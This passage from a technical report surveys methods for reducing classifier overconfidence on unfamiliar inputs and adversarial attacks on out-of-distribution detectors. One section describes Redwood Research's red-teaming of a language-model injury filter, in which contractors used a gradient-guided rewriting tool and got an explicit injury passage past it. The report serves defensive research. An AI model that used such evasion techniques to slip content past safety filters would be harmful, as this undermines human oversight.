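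A test that varied the number of outlier classes shows the effect of variety more directly. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of rejected images that are OOD, averaged over thresholds. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 78.5% when trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Adding more classes barely helped. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 of the web photos worked almost as well as the larger sample.

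Synthetic outliers did worse in the same study. When the researchers used familiar images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and was no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input. Giving more weight to the most difficult real outliers improved detection of the hardest test images but slightly worsened detection of noise. A generator that concentrates on near-data images risks the same trade-off.

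### BOOD: images from just across a class boundary

Outlier exposure takes whatever its collection happens to contain. BOOD, the 2025 method of Liao and colleagues, aims its images at the boundaries between classes, where a classifier changes its answer. It works as follows:

1. Train a network that turns images into lists of numbers, called features, so that the features of each training image match those of its class name. The class-name features come from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.
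2. Change each training image's features in steps of 0.015 per number, in the direction that makes the correct class less likely, and count the steps until the predicted class changes. Keep the 5% of images that need the fewest steps.
3. Push the features of those images across the boundary, then two steps further.
4. Put the changed features in place of the class name in a prompt for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text. Generate 1,000 images per class.
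5. Train the final classifier on the real images, with an extra loss that separates them from the generated ones.

The second step resembles PGD but changes the features instead of the pixels. It searches against a network that no longer changes, so the network does not adapt in response to the search.

Liao and colleagues tested which parts of their boundary-based method matter, using a CIFAR-100 classifier. Starting from random training images instead of those nearest a boundary reduced AUROC from 97.4% to 89.8%. Keeping the nearest images but not pushing them across the boundary reduced it to 7.8%, far below guessing. Stable Diffusion was probably producing ordinary pictures of the familiar classes, so the classifier learned to reject images it should have accepted. The method therefore has to move images far enough to cross the boundary, but not so far that they enter another familiar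 class. They list the difficulty of tuning as a limitation.

An earlier method, DreamOOD, also uses Stable Diffusion but picks features from sparse regions without looking for class boundaries. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it rejected 60% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-100, while BOOD rejected 89%. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, DreamOOD rejected 61% and BOOD rejected 65%.

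Liao and colleagues also compared accuracy on the familiar classes:

| Familiar data | Ordinary training | Boundary-seeking generator | DreamOOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 70.1% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 87.6% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

The loss of eight or nine points with the boundary-seeking generator is far worse than anything Lee and colleagues reported. Poor settings could explain part of it, but a residual network was also hard to train with that generator in the 2019 re-run.

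BOOD took about 16.7 hours on CIFAR-100, including 7.5 hours to generate images, 8.5 to train the final classifier, and only six minutes to find and cross the boundaries. The total excludes the training of CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which the method uses pretrained. The method may therefore work poorly on images unlike those Stable Diffusion was trained on, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. A clinic's skin scans could be one example.

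BOOD's results also measure detection rather than the confidence a user sees. Its extra loss acts on the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards, and Liao and colleagues don't report average confidence on OOD images.

### Blending images with optimal transport

In January 2026, Tang and colleagues published a method that needs no outside images and does aim for an even spread. It relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Their method has five steps:

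1. Train an autoencoder to compress each training image into a code of 256 numbers, or 1,024 for ImageNet.
2. Spread random points over the space of codes. Assign each point to a training code so that every code gets an equal share and the total squared distance is as small as possible. The points assigned to one code form its cell.
3. Measure the angle between the codes of neighbouring cells, and keep the 10% of pairs with the largest angles.
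4. Draw a random point for each kept pair and blend the two codes, giving more weight to the code whose cell center is closer.
5. Decode the blends into images. Train the classifier on batches in which half the images are real and half are blends, with equal class probabilities as the target for the blends.

Step 2 assigns each point z to the code y with the largest value of y·z + h, where h is an offset that makes that code's cell larger or smaller. Suppose the points lie between 0 and 1 and there are two codes, 0.2 and 0.6. Without offsets, every point above zero goes to 0.6. With offsets of 0.1 for the first code and −0.1 for the second, the two values are equal at z = 0.5, so each code gets half of the points. For step 4, suppose the random point is at distance 1 from one cell center and 3 from the other. The nearer center then gets a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25.

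A large angle means two neighbouring cells lead to very different images, so a blend is likely to mix features of both. The procedure uses neither the classifier nor the labels. Even so, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 91% confidence on the blends, so many of them were failure inputs before training began.

Tang and colleagues compared their method with several older ones, training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 each time. The first four rows give average confidence on OOD images:

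| | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET | Outlier exposure | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| LSUN classrooms | 77.2% | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 30.4% |
| Textures | 86.3% | 72.5% | 78.6% | 67.7% | 48.8% |
| Test error on CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

The new method lowered confidence most on all four test sets. On SVHN, confidence came close to the ideal of 10%. CIFAR-100 remained difficult because the lower confidence didn't improve the ranking of familiar photos above unfamiliar ones. AUROC fell slightly, from 88.4% after ordinary training to 87.2%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photos, the classifier wrongly accepted 63% of the CIFAR-100 photos, compared with 65% after ordinary training.

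The older methods did much worse in Tang and colleagues' experiments than in their original papers. ACET had cut confidence on SVHN from 80% to 26% in Hein and colleagues' experiments, but here it made almost no difference. Outlier exposure also left confidence high, at 81% on CIFAR-100. Differences in networks and settings may explain the gap, and Tang and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than the others.

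Test error rose on all six datasets, including from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet, although the paper states that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. This may be because the method ignores labels, so some blends could combine two pictures of the same class and still look familiar. The gain was also smaller on ImageNet, where average confidence fell by 3 to 9 percentage points on the five OOD test sets and the share of wrongly accepted images changed by less than 4 points.

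Some of the published figures can't be right. The paper reports that after training with the blends, the CIFAR-100 classifier had an average confidence of 83.9% on familiar photos and an accuracy of 72.3%. The expected calibration error can't be smaller than the 11.6-point gap between these averages, yet the paper gives it as 6.9%. For the SVHN classifiers, confidence on noise matches confidence on familiar digits to the second decimal in six of nine columns, which looks like a copying error. The large drops in the CIFAR-10 table need an independent re-run before anyone relies on them.

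### Training on noise before the real data

The simplest method uses random noise only at the start, training the network on it briefly before any real data. KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, a press release from the South Korean university, describes a paper on this method published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on April 9, 2026. According to the release, networks trained this way gave lower confidence to unfamiliar data and detected it better, but the release includes no figures.

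Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, had already described the idea in more detail. Each training input is an image of Gaussian noise, and its label is a class drawn at random. Both are new at every step, so the network can't memorize which label belongs to which image. It minimizes its expected cross-entropy loss by giving every class the same probability. For example, if a network with three classes gives a noise image the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, its loss is 0.11 when the label is the first class and 3.00 otherwise, for an average of 2.03. With equal probabilities, the loss is always 1.10.

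That average equals CEDA's penalty on the same image, but CEDA applies the penalty throughout training, while noise pretraining applies it only at the start. Noise pretraining needs no outside data, no second network and no weight to balance two losses.

The experiments used plain networks with two to six layers, trained on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 photos. Pretraining reduced the calibration error in every condition tested, most of all for deeper networks trained on little data. It also raised accuracy. Cheon and Paik tested OOD detection on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Average confidence on these photos moved towards 10% and AUROC rose, but they show these results only as graphs.

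SVHN is a favorable test for noise pretraining. CEDA also made a CIFAR-10 classifier much less confident about SVHN's house numbers, but the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-100 photos stayed at 76%. Noise pretraining may also leave confidence high on CIFAR-100. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks. They expect the results to hold for larger models but haven't shown it.

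Cheon and Paik also argue that the usual random starting weights are a cause of overconfidence, because untrained networks already favor some classes. Pretraining removes that bias, and the later improvement in calibration suggests that the starting weights matter. But they are probably not the only cause, since the cross-entropy loss still rewards ever higher confidence later in training. Cheon and Paik used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that works against this, but their networks without pretraining were still overconfident. Better starting weights also don't exempt the finished network from the theorem about ReLU networks far from the data.

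### Is a learned opponent worth its cost?

For photos, the alternatives do better than the generator in direct comparisons. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* took classifiers already trained with Lee and colleagues' generator and fine-tuned them with real outliers, which raised AUROC by about eight points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100. BOOD's advantage over the generator is even larger. Outlier exposure increases training compute by perhaps a quarter, while joint training with the generator multiplies it by three to seven.

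Those comparisons aren't quite fair, because outlier exposure and BOOD use outside data and the generator doesn't. Noise and optimal transport don't need outside data either, but neither Hein and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested a jointly trained generator. None of these studies includes ConfGAN.

The closest available comparison is between Hein and colleagues' results and Zheng and colleagues' re-run of ConfGAN, both with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. CEDA raised the share of rejected SVHN images from 22% to 85% but left the share of rejected LSUN classroom images at about a third. ConfGAN rejected somewhat fewer SVHN images than the ordinary classifier but far more shrunken LSUN scenes. The networks and the LSUN images differed, so this is only a hint that noise and a learned generator may correct different failures. If so, adding noise to ConfGAN's batches would improve it with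 little extra work.

CEDA and ACET provide the best test of whether adapting the training inputs to the classifier is worthwhile, because both start from the same noise and only ACET searches from there for inputs that make the classifier confident. In the original experiments, the search helped the SVHN classifier but did not improve the CIFAR-10 classifier's response to other photos. In Tang and colleagues' re-run, ACET gave lower confidence than CEDA on all four sets of real OOD images when the classifier was trained on SVHN, but higher confidence on all four when it was trained on CIFAR-10. That is little benefit for about 14 times the computation, unless the classifier also has to withstand deliberate attacks.

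What the training inputs look like also seems to matter more than how overconfident the classifier initially is on them. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 99.98% confidence on ACET's noise and only 85% on the real images used for outlier exposure. Yet training on the noise hardly changed its confidence on SVHN, while training on the real images lowered it to 56%. A generator rewarded for inputs that make the classifier confident could likewise produce strange inputs that do little to lower its confidence on other unfamiliar data.

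Targeting the classifier's weak points can still help when the search is among realistic images. BOOD's gain over DreamOOD on CIFAR-100 came from a search that added about three minutes to a 16.7-hour run. But that search ran once, against a fixed network, so it doesn't show that the generator and classifier must keep training against each other.

A jointly trained generator makes most sense where no varied outside data or ready-made image model exists, as with unusual scans or sensor readings, but someone still has to get it to work on that kind of data. "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" left the generator out of its tests on larger photos and text because it couldn't produce them reliably. For ordinary photo classifiers, outlier exposure is the better first choice, because training a generator alongside the classifier has yet to prove worth the extra effort.

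## Does confidence stay low when someone attacks the finished classifier?

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the OOD images without looking at the classifier. An attacker can alter such an image until the classifier becomes confident. Suppose a two-class classifier is completely unsure about a small colour photo, and the gap between its scores changes at a rate of 0.1 with each of the photo's 3,072 pixel values. Randomly raising or lowering every value by 8/255, a change too small to notice, typically moves the gap by only about 0.17, because most of the effects cancel out. Confidence then rises from 50% to 54%. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change to widen the gap, the gap reaches 9.6 and confidence rises to 99.99%.

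### Why the training generator is a weak test

Even if the classifier has low confidence on the generator's images, other failure inputs may remain. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image can reach a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional image space. Each round of joint training also ends with an update to the classifier, so it has already adjusted to the generator's latest images. And ConfGAN's generator can stop finding failures while many remain elsewhere.

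A fair test freezes the classifier's weights and runs a new search, usually with PGD, for inputs that make it confident, starting from OOD images that weren't used in training. None of the experiments described so far with Lee and colleagues' generator or ConfGAN includes such a search. Passing the test wouldn't prove that confidence always stays low, because PGD can get stuck before it finds a failure.

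### The 2022 re-examination

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argue that earlier defences looked robust because the tests were weak. Some researchers limited the change to 1/255 per pixel value, or attacked only the OOD images. Others attacked the predicted label instead of the detector's score.

The attack's target matters a great deal. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to the network, had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack targeted the label, but only 54.4% when it targeted the detector's score. The label attack was strong, reducing classification accuracy to 41.9%, but it was a poor test of the detector because it didn't target the detector's score.

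Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore ran PGD directly on each detector's score, with a limit of 8/255. They lowered the score on familiar images, raised it on OOD images, or did both. The OOD images came from eight datasets, including LSUN scenes, flowers and birds. The table gives average AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
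|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ordinary confidence | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenGAN on pixels | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
| OSAD, ordinary confidence | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% |
| ALOE, ordinary confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

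Of these methods, OpenGAN is the closest to the contest in this report. It trains a discriminator against a generator, then uses the discriminator as the OOD detector. On pixels, a new search for inputs that fool the detector took it from 81.8% to almost complete failure, so learning to recognize its generator's images gave it hardly any protection. ALOE uses the confidence loss with real outliers, but runs PGD on both the familiar images and the outliers before each update. It held up better than OpenGAN, but was barely above guessing when the OOD images were attacked.

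With both groups attacked, every earlier method in the main comparison did worse than guessing, and the best reached 41.5%. But this test lets the attacker change both scores in each comparison. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.9, an OOD image scores 0.6, and an attack can move either score by 0.2. Raising the OOD score to 0.8 leaves the order intact, but also lowering the familiar score to 0.7 reverses it. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked only the OOD images, which is the relevant case for OOD overconfidence, several defences stayed above 50%, though even the best result, 64.8%, was poor.

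### ATD: a generator plus adversarial training

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), keeps a generator but doesn't rely on it alone. It starts with a classifier that has already learned to resist small perturbations and removes its last layer. The remaining network f turns images into features. A generator G makes artificial features, and a discriminator D learns to tell features of familiar images from everything else. The training objective is

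$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\log \min_{x^*} D(f(x^*))\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\log\left(1 - \max_{x^*} D(f(x^*))\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\right]$$

Here x* is any image within the allowed distance of the training image x. Before the discriminator trains on the images, PGD perturbs familiar ones to lower the discriminator's output and real outliers, which are food photos, to raise it. PGD isn't applied to the generated features, because the generator already makes them to fool the discriminator. The weight α is 0.5.

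When both groups were attacked, ATD's AUROC was 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% on CIFAR-100. The comparison was slightly unfair to ATD, which faced 100 PGD steps while the methods in the main comparison faced ten. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tried attacks on ATD that had been made against seven other detectors. ATD's AUROC stayed at 86.5% or higher under these attacks, which is some evidence that PGD hadn't failed to find a useful gradient.

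Much of the protection seems to come from the features. With features from an ordinary classifier, the AUROC was 2.9% when both groups were attacked. With robust features but no PGD during the discriminator's training, it was 51.1%. Generating whole images instead of features gave at most 56.0%. All of these versions keep the generator, so they don't show how much it contributes. ATD's detector is a separate network, so it doesn't change the classifier's stated confidence.

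A toy experiment in the same paper shows why it is difficult to protect both familiar and OOD points. Training on attacked familiar points pushed the detector's boundary away from them, while training on attacked OOD points moved it back toward them. If a familiar point and an OOD point are 1 unit apart and an attacker can move either by 0.6, no boundary between them is safe from both attacks.

### Replacing the generator with a search

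In *Analyzing and Improving Generative Adversarial Training for Generative Modeling and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yin, Li and Rohde (2020) trace the weakness of an ordinary discriminator to the order in which the generator and discriminator act. In the theory of generative adversarial networks, the generator first fixes a distribution of images, and the discriminator then responds to it. The discriminator therefore needs good answers only on those images and the real ones, and its output is undefined everywhere else.

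Generative adversarial training reverses the order. The detector D commits first, and its opponent moves to wherever D gives the highest output. For one familiar input x and one input x′ chosen by the opponent, the detector's payoff is

$$\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(x'))$$

If the detector outputs 0.5 everywhere, the payoff is log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39. If it outputs 0.8 at a single OOD point, the opponent moves there and the payoff drops to log 0.5 + log 0.2 = −2.30. Yin and colleagues prove that the best detector outputs 0.5 on the familiar data and at most 0.5 everywhere else.

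In practice, a gradient search plays the opponent:

1. Draw a batch of familiar images and a batch of varied outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Change each outlier in K small steps that raise the detector's output.
3. Update the detector to raise its output on the familiar images and lower it on the changed outliers.
4. Repeat, increasing K in stages so that the search reaches further.

As with ACET, the opponent can't collapse into producing only a few examples, but the results depend on the starting images. In two dimensions, starting the search from one corner left high outputs elsewhere, while spreading the starting points over the whole space removed them. Starting from uniform noise didn't work for real images, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the noise being far from the thin region that photos occupy.

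They also argue that with a large enough network and starting points everywhere, training eventually removes every false peak in the detector's output. The proof has a gap because it assumes a finite total can't decrease infinitely many times, but a total can keep halving forever.

The table gives AUROCs when an attacker changes only the OOD images. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 detectors and 0.03 for the SVHN detectors.

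| Training | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 11.0% | 62.5% |
| ACET | 88.0% | 74.5% | 99.5% |
| Yin and colleagues, no search | 1.0% | 7.1% | |
| Yin and colleagues, with search | 91.8% | 81.8% | 99.7% |

Outlier exposure fails under attack. ACET does far better because it trains on the worst nearby version of each outlier, not just the outlier itself, although searching for those versions brought little benefit on unaltered photos. The older methods' figures come from an earlier paper that used its own attacks, so small differences in the table mean little. The 0.01 limit for CIFAR-10 is also only about a third of the 8/255 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed.

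The CIFAR-10 detector needed only five search steps, while the SVHN detector used 45. Both detectors only distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images, so a user who wants class labels still needs a separate classifier.

### Choosing harder outliers

*ATOM* (2020) combines adversarial training with a step that searches a large pool of real outliers and selects those close to the boundary between what the detector accepts and rejects.

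Suppose familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1 on a line, and outliers are spread evenly from 1 to 101. Among 49 random outliers, the nearest is on average 2 units from the familiar data. The detector can put its boundary anywhere in that gap without making a training error, so it might accept an OOD input at 2.5. If a developer draws 9,999 outliers and trains on the nearest 49, all 49 will lie within about half a unit of the familiar data, so the boundary has to be much closer to it. A tight boundary also leaves room for a margin, so an attacker can't move an OOD input across the boundary by shifting it slightly.

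This resembles the boundary-seeking generator's task, except that ATOM finds real images instead of generating them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' attack on OOD images reduced ATOM's AUROC from 98.3% to 44.7% on CIFAR-10, but only from 92.5% to 72.8% on CIFAR-100. ATD scored 73.9% on the same CIFAR-100 test, so its generator and robust features gained almost nothing over well-chosen outliers there. ATOM's very low score when both groups are attacked is less surprising, because its design protects only against changes to OOD images.

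### Proving an upper bound

Each of these defences survives only the searches that someone has tried. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) instead proves a limit on the confidence that any small change to a given OOD image can produce. The method, guaranteed OOD detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value by the range that an attacker could reach, then calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, layer by layer. At the end, it has an upper bound u on how far the score of class k can exceed that of class l. The confidence then satisfies

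$$\text{confidence} \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

where u is zero when k and l are the same class.

The bound is always valid but can be loose. Suppose two pixels both start at 0.5 and can each move by 0.1. One ReLU unit computes twice the first pixel minus twice the second, and another computes the reverse, so each unit can reach 0.4. If the score gap between two classes is three times the sum of the units, interval propagation bounds the gap at 2.4, which allows a confidence of 92%. But the two units can't both be positive at once, so the gap never exceeds 1.2 and confidence never exceeds 77%. This looseness accumulates across the layers of a deep network.

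GOOD therefore trains the classifier to keep the bound itself low around OOD images. Minimizing the bound directly is difficult on SVHN and CIFAR-10 because the bound on the score gap can be several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary classification loss. The paper uses a modified loss instead.

The proof covers every image within a fixed distance of one particular OOD image, whatever method an attacker uses, but not larger changes or OOD images that nobody has checked. A defence without such a proof can do better than GOOD against actual attacks. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, GOOD's AUROC on attacked SVHN images was 58.9%, compared with 88.0% for ACET, which has no such proof. GOOD did much better with SVHN as the familiar data, reaching 98.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 photos.

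*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* adds a second network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar, and bounds only that network. The final prediction mixes the classifier's answer with an even spread across the classes, weighted by that estimate. If the estimate can't exceed 0.3 for any input near an OOD image, then with ten classes the final confidence can't exceed 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 37%, even if the classifier is certain. The classifier doesn't need interval training, so it keeps high accuracy and detects unaltered OOD images about as well as outlier exposure does.

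*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* guarantees that confidence is spread evenly across classes for inputs very far from the training data, but its method's AUROC on attacked SVHN images was 14.8% in Yin and colleagues' comparison. Those images were not far enough from the training data for the guarantee to help.

### Failures found by people

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on text, with people searching for failure inputs (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). It trained a language model to read three sentences of a story and judge whether a proposed next sentence introduces an injury. The classifier failed when it labelled a sentence that introduced an injury as safe.

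The researchers trained the classifier on ordinary story excerpts, then added failures in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. GPT-3, a language model, then produced another 12,514 by paraphrasing such examples. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements, sorted by how much they lowered the injury score. The tool is a form of gradient-guided search, but a person checked that the rewritten text still described an injury.

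Contractors then attacked the finished classifiers afresh. The table gives the average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on failures | 13 minutes (12–14) | 20 minutes (16–24) |
| After all three rounds | 26 minutes (24–29) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Training on failures roughly doubled the effort needed to find a new one, but a determined person could still do it in under an hour. Tests on ordinary text would not have shown this improvement. On that text, the classifiers with and without the training each missed two of 2,447 injuries, at a threshold so cautious that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

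In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) later judged that the team's first announcement had been too positive. A colleague had used the tool for about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline cases, such as an indirect hint at an earlier killing, so the training data included few failures this blatant.

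He also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing signs of the attack. Many contractors reused a few simple tactics, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. A classifier can learn to flag text with those signs without getting better at recognizing injuries. The same could happen with a generator whose images share a visible flaw. dmz recommends many small rounds, updating the classifier after each, so that old tactics stop working and attackers have to find new ones.

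The project measured missed injuries, not confidence on OOD inputs. Every passage had a correct label to teach, which an OOD image lacks.

### Attacks on detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer evaluations mostly test detectors added to an already trained classifier. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked several of these detectors with 40 steps of PGD. They also tested their own defence, ROSS, which adds random noise to an input 25 times and takes the median of the detector's scores. If the median is high enough for the input to look familiar, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the 25 scores agree closely, on the assumption that scores on out-of-distribution images tend to be less stable.

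The next table gives the average AUROC on six OOD test sets when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data and an attack raises the scores of OOD images. The fDBD detector estimates how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundaries.

| Detector | Limit of 2/255 | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Overall level of the class scores | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
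| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| Ordinary confidence with ROSS | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

So an ordinary classifier in 2026 is as easy to fool as the ones from 2022. ROSS helps a lot at the smaller limits, but at 8/255 even the best version is not much better than guessing. More noise improves detection under attack but worsens it otherwise. In a version built on another score, a small amount of noise gave an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% at 8/255. Four times as much noise lowered the first figure to 84.7% and raised the second to 54.3%.

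The figures for ROSS may also be too high, because the attack targeted the underlying score and not the final ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues did attack ROSS itself at 4/255 and found that attack weaker, which they attribute to noisy gradients. A better attack on the complete detector could still lower the figures.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also broadens the test, by averaging results over five kinds of attack and one condition without an attack. That guards against tuning a defence to a single attack, but an average can hide poor performance against one of them. A detector with an AUROC of 10% under one attack and 90% in the other five conditions averages 77%, and an attacker would choose the attack that works.

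Two studies from October 2026 attacked familiar images to make the classifier mislabel them. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that confidence separated unaltered images from attacked ones with an AUROC of only 37% when pixel changes were limited to 2/255, meaning the attacked images usually got the higher confidence. Checking whether the predicted label stayed the same after mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, raised the AUROC to 83%. An attacker who also penalized unstable predictions could evade this check, but changed the label much less often.

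*TriScore* (2026) found no such protection for its own detector, which combines the overall level of the class scores with two checks based on altered inputs. Its attack has a setting that balances evading the detector against changing the label. The table shows the share of images that were both mislabelled and undetected when the threshold rejects 5% of unaltered familiar images.

| Classifier | Attack on the label only | Best attack on label and detector |
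|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The Swin-T classifier looked the safest under the label attack but was the easiest to defeat once the attack took the detector into account. Too much emphasis on evasion made the attack less effective, and at the highest setting it succeeded on only 15% to 24% of images. Images made to fool *TriScore* also got past five standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attack hadn't targeted them.
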